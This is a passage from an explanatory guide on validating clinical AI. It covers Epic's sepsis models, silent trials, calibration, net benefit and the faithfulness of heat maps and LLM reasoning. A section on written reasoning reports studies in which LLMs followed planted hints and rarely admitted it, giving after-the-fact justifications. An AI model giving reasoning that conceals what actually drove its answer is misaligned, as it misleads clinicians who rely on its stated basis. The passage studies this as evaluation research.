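All of these problems are relevant to the best-studied case, an alarm for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it used a weighted sum of data from the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

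Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%). Set to alert at scores of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63.

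The model also found few patients whom doctors had overlooked. It flagged 183 people with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalizations flagged.

Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, explained the gap between the two AUCs in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognized, at the time they recognized it. Singh thought Epic had used the wrong definition of sepsis, not that it had made an error in its analysis. His explanation fits the results from another hospital, where researchers identified cases from diagnosis codes and measured an AUC of 0.83 for the same version of the model.

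Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic's reply that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the ward. Epic added that each health system has to tune the model before use, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

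The point about tuning is fair, but the one about the threshold is weak because a score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed even more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold, and it is too low for any threshold to work well.

Three years later, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the first version owed to treatment that had already begun. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations and changed only which scores they counted:

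| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Part of the drop may instead come from the record containing less information that early in a stay. Even so, a hospital that looked only at the first row would have bought an alarm that mostly flagged patients its doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

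Other hospitals have had poor results like Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for the first version from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nine of those sites come from a single study of more than 800,000 encounters, in which the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Sepsis occurred in about 12% of hospitalizations at the two hospitals where the model did worst, and in 4% to 5% at the two where it did best. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from their other conditions.

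### The second version

Epic replaced the model in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. It uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition had not existed when it developed the first model. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

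The largest test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained the model beforehand. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 study. To compare the health systems, the team found, for each one, the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

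| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The model did best at hospitals where more of the sepsis began before patients arrived. Those cases seem to be easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward.

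Doctors saw the alerts during the study, which is a weakness because Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues doubt this had a large effect, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the old version had already been sending alerts.

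Measured performance also depends on how researchers count the alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals around Boston, where the second version ran without retraining and no one saw its scores. They first used the common method, which takes only each patient's highest score, and found an AUC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

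The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences. However, the four-system study also scored individual predictions, over four hours, and got 0.75 to 0.86, so some of the drop at Tufts must come from the details of the method or from differences between the hospitals. Wong and colleagues recommend a popular way to reduce the alert burden, which is to silence repeat alerts for a patient. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a later correct one.

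Epic's separate model for children had a worse result in October 2026. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that the model identified 36% of the 189 sepsis cases among 166,943 emergency visits in New York, and 22% of the cases in Black children. Epic replied that the researchers had used different sepsis criteria from the model's, and that children at an Atlanta hospital had received fluids faster after the hospital introduced the model. It also said that each organization validates and configures the model for its own patients.

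Hospitals that want an alarm from another maker have the option of a system from Johns Hopkins University. According to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026), the FDA approved it in May, and the university reports that it has reduced sepsis deaths by nearly 20%. A hospital that buys it would still need to decide how to respond to its alerts and find out how many to expect.

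### Running the system silently

The safest way to begin a local validation is a silent trial, in which the system processes real patients' data as they arrive and stores its output where clinicians cannot see it. This prevents the system's alerts from influencing the diagnoses used to judge it. The trial also tests the system's connection to the hospital's scanners and records, which a test on a prepared set of past cases would not.

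*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that other hospitals could copy. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England, retrained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. It then ran the model silently on 198,494 new encounters between March and August 2024, before deciding whether to use it.

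Next, the hospital has to establish which patients had sepsis. The Boston researchers did this three times, once with Sepsis-3, once with a definition for hospital quality reporting and once with a definition for public health surveillance. The same scores on the same patients gave AUCs of 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital should therefore choose its definition before it sees any results, based on what it wants doctors to do after an alert. The researchers also read 35 randomly chosen patient records to check that their computer queries had applied the definitions correctly.

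For the invented pneumonia system, radiologists who have not seen the output would have to settle each diagnosis, using follow-up to help. They cannot save much work by checking only a sample of the unflagged films. If 2% of patients have pneumonia, 884 patients are unflagged, and 2 of them are sick. A random sample of 100 would include neither sick patient almost four times out of five, and the radiologists might then conclude that the system misses nobody.

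### How many sick patients a usable estimate needs

The number of sick patients limits how precisely a hospital can estimate sensitivity, and adding healthy patients doesn't help. If the hypothetical system finds 18 of 20 sick patients, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to justify a purchase. The hospital can estimate specificity much more precisely, because 980 healthy patients give an interval of 88% to 92%.

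*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more, based on tests of six published models on samples of different sizes. With 200, the confidence interval for a sensitivity of 90% is about 85% to 93%, slightly narrower than with 100. If 2% of patients have the disease, a hospital needs to test about 5,000 people to find 100 cases, or 10,000 to find 200.

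These are rules of thumb, and *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found that simulations gave more reliable sample sizes. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) explains how to calculate the number for a particular study. A hospital without a statistician can still use 100 as a threshold and should put little trust in any result below it, good or bad.

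### Checking the probabilities

Some systems display a probability instead of a yes or no. The hospital can check whether these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often patients actually have the disease. It groups patients by the probability they received, then counts how many in each group had the disease. About one in five of the patients given 20% should have it. A system can rank patients well and still fail this test, because halving every probability would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

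Moving to a hospital where the disease is rarer is a common way to spoil calibration. Suppose the invented system learned from patients of whom 10% were sick and shows "50%" beside each flag, which was correct there. At 2% frequency the right figure is 16%. If nothing but the frequency differs, the hospital can correct the display by multiplying the odds of disease by

(0.02 ÷ 0.98) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.18.

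A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.18 gives 0.18 to 1, or a probability of about 15%.

Epic's score is easy to misread in the same way, since it runs from 0 to 100 but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When Dutta and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities, the scores were off by about 5 percentage points on average under the Sepsis-3 definition, a large error given that only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%.

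### Comparing groups of patients

Average performance can hide poor performance in some groups. In the Tufts data, the model had an AUC of 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. At a single threshold of 25, it missed 65% of sepsis cases in the younger group and flagged 32% of the older patients who did not have sepsis. Performance was similar across sexes and races. The four-system study found no sign that race, ethnicity, sex or age changed performance beyond what the different rates of sepsis would explain.

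The hospital also has to check the model's performance separately in each care setting. At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Over a whole encounter, its AUC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. Two thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and such patients are mostly easy to rank as low risk. The 0.75 is therefore the relevant figure for a hospital that wants an alarm for admitted patients.

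Sample size is again a problem when groups are small. Only 54 of the young Tufts patients had sepsis, so although the measured sensitivity was 35%, the true value could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%. A hospital cannot conclude that a system is fair from a comparison this imprecise. To make the comparison more precise, it can collect more cases or pool its cases with those of other hospitals.

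### Choosing a threshold

Neither the AUC nor sensitivity takes account of how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Net benefit does, by using the doctor's own threshold for treatment. Call this threshold *t*, the lowest probability of disease at which she would treat. If she would treat at 10%, she accepts treating nine people without the disease in order to treat one who has it, so each false alarm costs a ninth as much as a true positive is worth. In general:

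net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

For the invented system at 2% frequency and a 10% threshold, net benefit is 0.018 − 0.098 × 1/9, or about +0.007. That is equivalent to finding 7 sick patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. If the treatment is riskier and the doctor would want a probability of 20% before treating, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true positive. Net benefit is then 0.018 − 0.098 × 1/4, or about −0.007. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so it would be better than using the system.

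The break-even threshold is about 16%, which equals the positive predictive value, because a doctor who treats every flagged patient is treating people who have a 16% chance of being sick.

The hospital may be able to rescue the system by making it stricter. Suppose a higher cut-off lowers sensitivity to 80% and raises specificity to 96%, so that the system finds 16 of the 20 sick patients with 39 false alarms:

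| Policy | Net benefit if doctors treat at 10% | Net benefit if doctors treat at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | −0.089 | −0.225 |
| Treat those flagged at the original cut-off | +0.007 | −0.007 |
| Treat those flagged at the stricter cut-off | +0.012 | +0.006 |

The stricter cut-off is better in both columns, even though it misses twice as many sick patients. The hospital should choose the cut-off on one set of patients and confirm it on another, because a cut-off can do well on a single set by chance.

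Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of treatment thresholds, as a decision curve. At Mass General Brigham, the curve showed a benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm. At a score of 9, the best-balanced cutoff for the whole population, the system caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases with a median warning of 3.4 hours. But it flagged 21% of all encounters, and staff would have had to evaluate almost nine patients to find one case. That many false alarms could be acceptable if an alert only prompts a nurse to recheck the patient, but they are much harder to defend if it prompts antibiotics.

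Net benefit is usually measured against treating nobody, which is rarely the real alternative, since doctors find most sick patients without the system's help. A hospital should also calculate the net benefit of its doctors' current decisions, and credit the system only with what it adds to that.

### Deciding which cases the system should decline

The hospital has to decide in advance which patients the system should not give a result for. The clearest cases are those outside its intended use. The pneumonia system should give no result for films from a portable machine, unusable images, or patients on a ventilator. It could also withhold scores close to the cut-off and pass those films to a radiologist.

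Any system looks more accurate when it declines difficult cases. Suppose the invented system declines to assess the 100 patients closest to the cut-off, of whom 4 are sick. Among the other 900, it might find 15 of 16 sick patients and raise 50 false alarms, giving a sensitivity and specificity of 94%. The software has not improved, and somebody now has to read 100 more films. A hospital should therefore ask what share of cases a system declines, how many of those patients were sick, and how accurate it is on the rest.

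For example, hospitals using Epic's second version follow the company's advice to disregard its scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The four-system study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count, and they made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity in the table above applies only to the remaining patients. At that threshold, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Doctors had probably already suspected an infection in many of the others, so the practical loss may be smaller than this figure suggests, but a buyer who sees only the 60% will expect too much.

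### What hospitals check before they use a system

A survey by ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Healthcare Dive reports from the same survey that 82% of the hospitals using predictive AI evaluated their tools for accuracy, 74% evaluated them for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored them after introduction.

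A less reassuring analysis of the 2023 survey found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to MedTech Dive. Practice may have improved in a year, but the two sets of figures may not be comparable, since a hospital can evaluate a tool by reading the vendor's report. Hospitals also reported all of these figures themselves, and the figures don't show how many sick patients an evaluation included or whether a bad result ever stopped a purchase.

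Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand want an AI tool's accuracy evaluated on the target population before it enters clinical use, in addition to a reading of the vendor's report. Their joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), also recommends monitoring for changes afterwards, which a later section covers. It suggests a higher standard of evidence, such as tests at several outside centres, for models whose workings nobody can follow.

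### Whether every hospital should repeat the validation

Hardly anyone disputes that local results matter. Even Epic told TechTarget that the need for local validation is consistent with the guidance it gives customers (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). People disagree about who should do the validation and for which products.

Some hospitals exempt certain devices from local oversight. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the rules at UW Health in Wisconsin, which validates predictive models on its own data and has clinicians review the results. Its committee does not necessarily oversee AI in an FDA-approved device, such as software that reads retinal photographs, if the hospital cannot modify the model and the model's performance is already well characterized.

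Exempting a hospital from local validation is a reasonable way to save effort for a device like IDx-DR, which went through a prospective trial and works with a single model of camera. But few devices have public evidence of that quality, so the exemption should depend on the evidence, not on the device's approval. An exempt hospital still has to work out the positive predictive value for its own patients.

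The other objection is that many hospitals can't validate a system properly. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system, or had built models themselves. According to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), 37% of independent hospitals use predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems.

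Small hospitals also see too few cases for validation, so money would not solve the whole problem. The Mass General Brigham trial included two critical access hospitals, which are small and remote. In five and a half months, they had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them, barely more than the minimum of 100 that Collins and colleagues recommend. Under the definition used for quality reporting, they had 19. At that rate they would need more than two years to reach 100, and Epic might release another version by then.

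If every hospital had to run a full validation, small hospitals would therefore either go without these systems or run tests too small to be informative. Hospitals can measure sensitivity better by pooling their data, as long as they have similar patients, equipment and routines. Each hospital can still check for itself whether the right data reach the system, how often it gives no result, how many alerts it produces in a week, and what share of healthy patients it flags, because these checks don't require many sick patients. A few hundred patients are enough to expose a wrongly connected laboratory feed or a false alarm rate twice the advertised one.

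Someone has to organize the pooling. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic Sepsis Model as one of four cases in which responsibility for validating and correcting clinical AI was not clearly assigned or consistently carried out. Epic leaves validation to its customers, although the company that supplies hospitals' health records is in the best position to compare results across sites. Of hospitals with predictive tools, 79% get some of them from that supplier. Paige Nong and colleagues, who analysed the 2023 survey, want public technical support for hospitals that cannot evaluate models alone. Nong pointed to the regional centres that the federal government had earlier set up to help medical facilities with electronic health records.

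## What an explanation can and cannot show

A hospital that has validated a system knows how often its flags are wrong, but a doctor who receives a flag still has to decide whether it is right. Manufacturers offer explanations to help with that decision, ranging from a coloured patch on an X-ray to several paragraphs of argument. These explanations differ greatly in what they reveal about the system.

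### How the main kinds work

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. Suppose the invented pneumonia system flags a film and shows a red patch over the lower right lung. Grad-CAM, a common method, computes this patch from the last layers of the network, which represent the film as a coarse grid. One of the networks in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) has a grid of 10 by 10 cells with 1,024 numbers in each, and each number measures how strongly a learned pattern is present there. Grad-CAM calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if each pattern were slightly stronger, and uses those amounts as weights. A cell with one pattern of strength 3 and weight 2, and another of strength 1 and weight −1, gets a total of (3 × 2) + (1 × −1) = 5. Negative totals become zero,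 and the software enlarges the grid to cover the film.

In a network of this design, the totals for all the cells add up to the pneumonia score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, before the negative totals are set to zero. The heat map therefore shows how the score is spread over the film and is not an independent check on it. It also shows only where the evidence was, so a doctor cannot tell from a red patch whether the network responded to a shadow in the lung or to a wire lying across it.

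Risk scores from the health record more often come with input weights, which divide the credit for a score among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. If a model has *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. Here |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's output given only those inputs. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when *i* is added.

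Take a model that estimates the risk of a serious infection from two inputs:

| What the model has | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 10% |
| Fever only | 20% |
| High white cell count only | 16% |
| Both | 50% |

The two findings can be added in either order, so each order counts for half. Fever gets ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 16) = 22 points, and the white cell count gets ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 20) = 18. Together they account for the 40-point rise from the starting risk to the final one.

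Fever by itself raises the risk by 10 points, but a doctor who sees "+22" beside it could easily think it raises the risk by 22. The other 12 are fever's share of the 24 points that appear only when both findings are present, which the formula splits equally. The weights also depend on how the software simulates a missing input. It usually substitutes values from other patients, and a different set of patients gives different weights.

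Some systems display similar past cases. For the flagged film, the software might compare the network's internal numbers with those of stored films and show the five closest, four from patients with confirmed pneumonia and one from a patient with heart failure. These films are the basis for the system's answer if it comes from a vote among them, but they only illustrate the answer if a separate search finds them afterwards. In both cases, the films are similar by the network's measure, and all five may have matched because they came from the same portable machine.

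Models built to be readable need no separate explanation, because a person can follow the whole calculation. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) retells the case of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and gave lower risks to those with asthma. In the training data, hospitals had often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment had saved many of them. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to admit, it would have sent these patients home. In a readable points score, the fault appears as a minus sign beside "asthma", and any lung doctor would object to it.

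An LLM explains its answers in sentences. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) uses exam questions such as one about a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large bubbles full of microbes. A model can cite the hair and the bubbles and conclude that he has Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. This explanation looks like a record of how the model reached the diagnosis. It can have influenced the diagnosis only if the model wrote it first, because a model's earlier text becomes part of its input.

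### Faithfulness and how to test it

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what produced the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines this strictly for heat maps, requiring a map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is whether the explanation looks right to a doctor. Suppose the pneumonia system relies on a marker in the corner of portable films. A red patch on the marker would look absurd but faithfully expose the fault, whereas a red patch on the lung would look sensible and hide it. Testers therefore cannot establish that explanations are faithful just by looking at them. They have to change something and see what happens to the explanation or the output.

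One test of a heat map replaces the weights the network learned in training with random numbers, which destroys its ability to recognize disease, and then computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it did not depend on what the network had learned and may only have traced the outlines in the film. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* credits Adebayo and colleagues with showing that some heat-map methods fail this test. Passing it shows only that training affects the map somehow.

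A more demanding test covers the regions that the heat map ranks highest, measures how far the score falls, and compares this with the fall after covering random regions. But a film with grey squares on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the squares themselves may lower the score. Hooker and colleagues retrained the network on the covered images to avoid this problem, and several heat map methods then did about as well as a random ranking. Other researchers fill the covered regions with content that resembles a real image.

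A tester can check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. The model answers a question once without the hint and once with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". If the answer switches to B, the hint caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

### What the tests found for heat maps

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied a three-part test to medical vision-language models. It checked whether the models' heat maps overlapped the diseased area more than shifted or random boxes did, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one part. Ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so the standard was achievable. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation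 Quality* (2026) found that larger models did not consistently produce better explanations.

A heat map that passes the test with randomized weights may still not help a doctor spot a wrong flag. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with two networks trained on X-rays from NIH, which they evaluated at NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi on 303,768 yes-or-no decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site. Both networks' heat maps passed the test. But on 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point on the better network's heat map fell inside the radiologists' outline only 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points marked by other radiologists.

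The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image the chest fills. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the result is 1.5. If heat maps revealed errors, wrong flags should have had lower values than correct ones. At NIH, this measure separated the two with an AUC of 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, which is about as good as guessing. The networks' confidence, measured as the score's distance from the cut-off, had AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66.

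Combining the heat map measure with confidence never improved the detection of wrong flags by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made detection worse for one network. Keeping only the most confident half of that network's Hanoi flags lowered the share of false flags from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most chest-centred heat maps lowered it only to 50%, and the same rule slightly raised the share at NIH.

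Chapagai and colleagues attribute confident false alarms to strong apparent evidence of disease, which is in the chest just as it is for a true case. Their measure is crude, because a map centred on the wrong lung would still score well. They also did not test how radiologists use the maps, and a radiologist might notice things the measure misses. Still, a heat map on the lungs is no reason to believe a flag, because most wrong flags have one too.

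### What the tests found for written reasoning

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, on 100 medical exam questions. When a question included a hint pointing to a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasoning. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others.

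A model may follow an explicit hint because it was trained to follow users' instructions, but a similar influence could easily occur in a hospital. If a referral letter contains the words "probably viral", an LLM may adopt that diagnosis and cite the patient's symptoms to support it, and the doctor will think she has an opinion independent of the letter.

The same study tested whether the models' answers depended on the reasons they gave. Each model had to explain its answer in up to five steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes this as consistent with the models making up their reasons after reaching an answer.

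An answer that stays the same after a clue is removed does not show that the model ignored the clue, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same disease. If a tester removes a boy's silver hair from the question, the bubbles in his white blood cells still point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, so the answer can stay the same even if the model used both clues. Afolabi and colleagues note that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the answer depends on the steps. They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, but for ChatGPT the first rate comes from only 8 questions and the second from 92. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points, as expected if the quoted facts had some effect on the answers.

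*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In several of its experiments, the text that models wrote after seeing a hint affected their answers even when it did not mention the hint. The results varied, and with one model and one type of hint the effect went the other way. Reasoning that fails the hint test can therefore still affect the answer, but it does not tell a doctor that the idea came from the referral letter, which the doctor needs to know.

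### Whether a doctor needs an explanation at all

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues point out that the same was true of general anaesthesia for many years, and that the precise effect of common antidepressants is still unknown. Treatments with convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because a theory of how breast cancer spreads implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, and clinical trials eventually proved the theory wrong. Some bioethicists conclude that a system with proven accuracy should be used even if it is opaque, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand leads to missed diagnoses.

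The comparison with drugs is persuasive when the evidence is comparable, but for most diagnostic AI it isn't. Very few AI devices have a registered trial that measured an outcome patients would notice. Unlike a drug, a diagnostic AI can also stop working reliably when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. The comparison is a good reason to require trials, but not a reason to accept an opaque system that hasn't been tested in one.

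Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor is justified in believing an opaque system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that it does comes from tests against known answers, checks that the results do not depend on incidental features of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts.

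Durán and Jongsma also argue against explanation tools. A heat map is produced by another algorithm, which a doctor can see into no better than the first, so the question of trust shifts to the second algorithm and remains unanswered. This argument works well against explanations that software computes afterwards, but it fails against a points score, where the model is itself the explanation. They are also not quite consistent about transparency. They present their account as not requiring it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

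They also don't think that reliability settles what a doctor should do. If a reliable system predicts sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, and another may wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) focus on this difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that one of the points that worried several critics was the idea that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

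Another difficulty is that a system's reliability describes its performance across many patients, while the doctor is treating one. She needs to know whether this patient resembles those on whom the system proved reliable. To judge that, she needs information about the system's data and limits, but little about its inner workings. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles very well if the photograph is good. A doctor who knows this can disregard the result for a blurred photograph, and understanding the algorithm's mathematics would not change her decision.

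Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, called case-level explanation a "false hope". They argued that current explanation methods can describe broadly how a system behaves but cannot provide reassurance about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. The results from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi support their argument about heat maps. Their conclusion is harder to extend to written reasoning, which contains claims a doctor can check, such as an LLM's statement that a patient's sodium level is low.

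Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that high-stakes fields such as medicine should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, she argues, it could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on readable models may defeat the purpose of using AI at all.

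The case for using a readable model instead of an opaque one depends on the data. When the inputs are age, blood pressure and laboratory values, a readable model may lose little accuracy, and a developer should have to show what an opaque one adds. The individual pixels of an X-ray have no medical meaning, so a readable model is much harder to build for images. IDx-DR is a compromise that uses separate detectors for signs eye doctors recognize. Readability does not guarantee quality. The first Epic Sepsis Model was a weighted sum that anyone with the weights could have followed, but it performed badly.

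The strongest argument for explanation, made by Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, is that a doctor who answers for a decision needs a traceable basis for it. A system can calculate what is probable, but the right decision for a patient also depends on that patient's values and circumstances. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* proposes a more modest standard, that physicians be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to the output.

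Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they do not fully understand. The analogy is imperfect, because a scanner produces an image for someone to interpret, while a diagnostic AI produces the interpretation. A blood test is a closer comparison, and doctors act on the results without tracing the chemistry. But they know what the test measures and what commonly distorts it, and makers of AI systems often do not supply equivalent information.

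Omeljančiuk and colleagues also cite evidence that complicates their own demand. When an AI agrees with a doctor's mistaken first impression, the doctor tends to accept the agreement uncritically, and explanations do not meaningfully reduce this tendency. *To explain or not to explain?* also mentions experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognize. A doctor may be entitled to an explanation even if it does not improve her decisions, and only experiments can show whether it does.

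### An experiment with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a faulty system. In an online study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each reviewed up to nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

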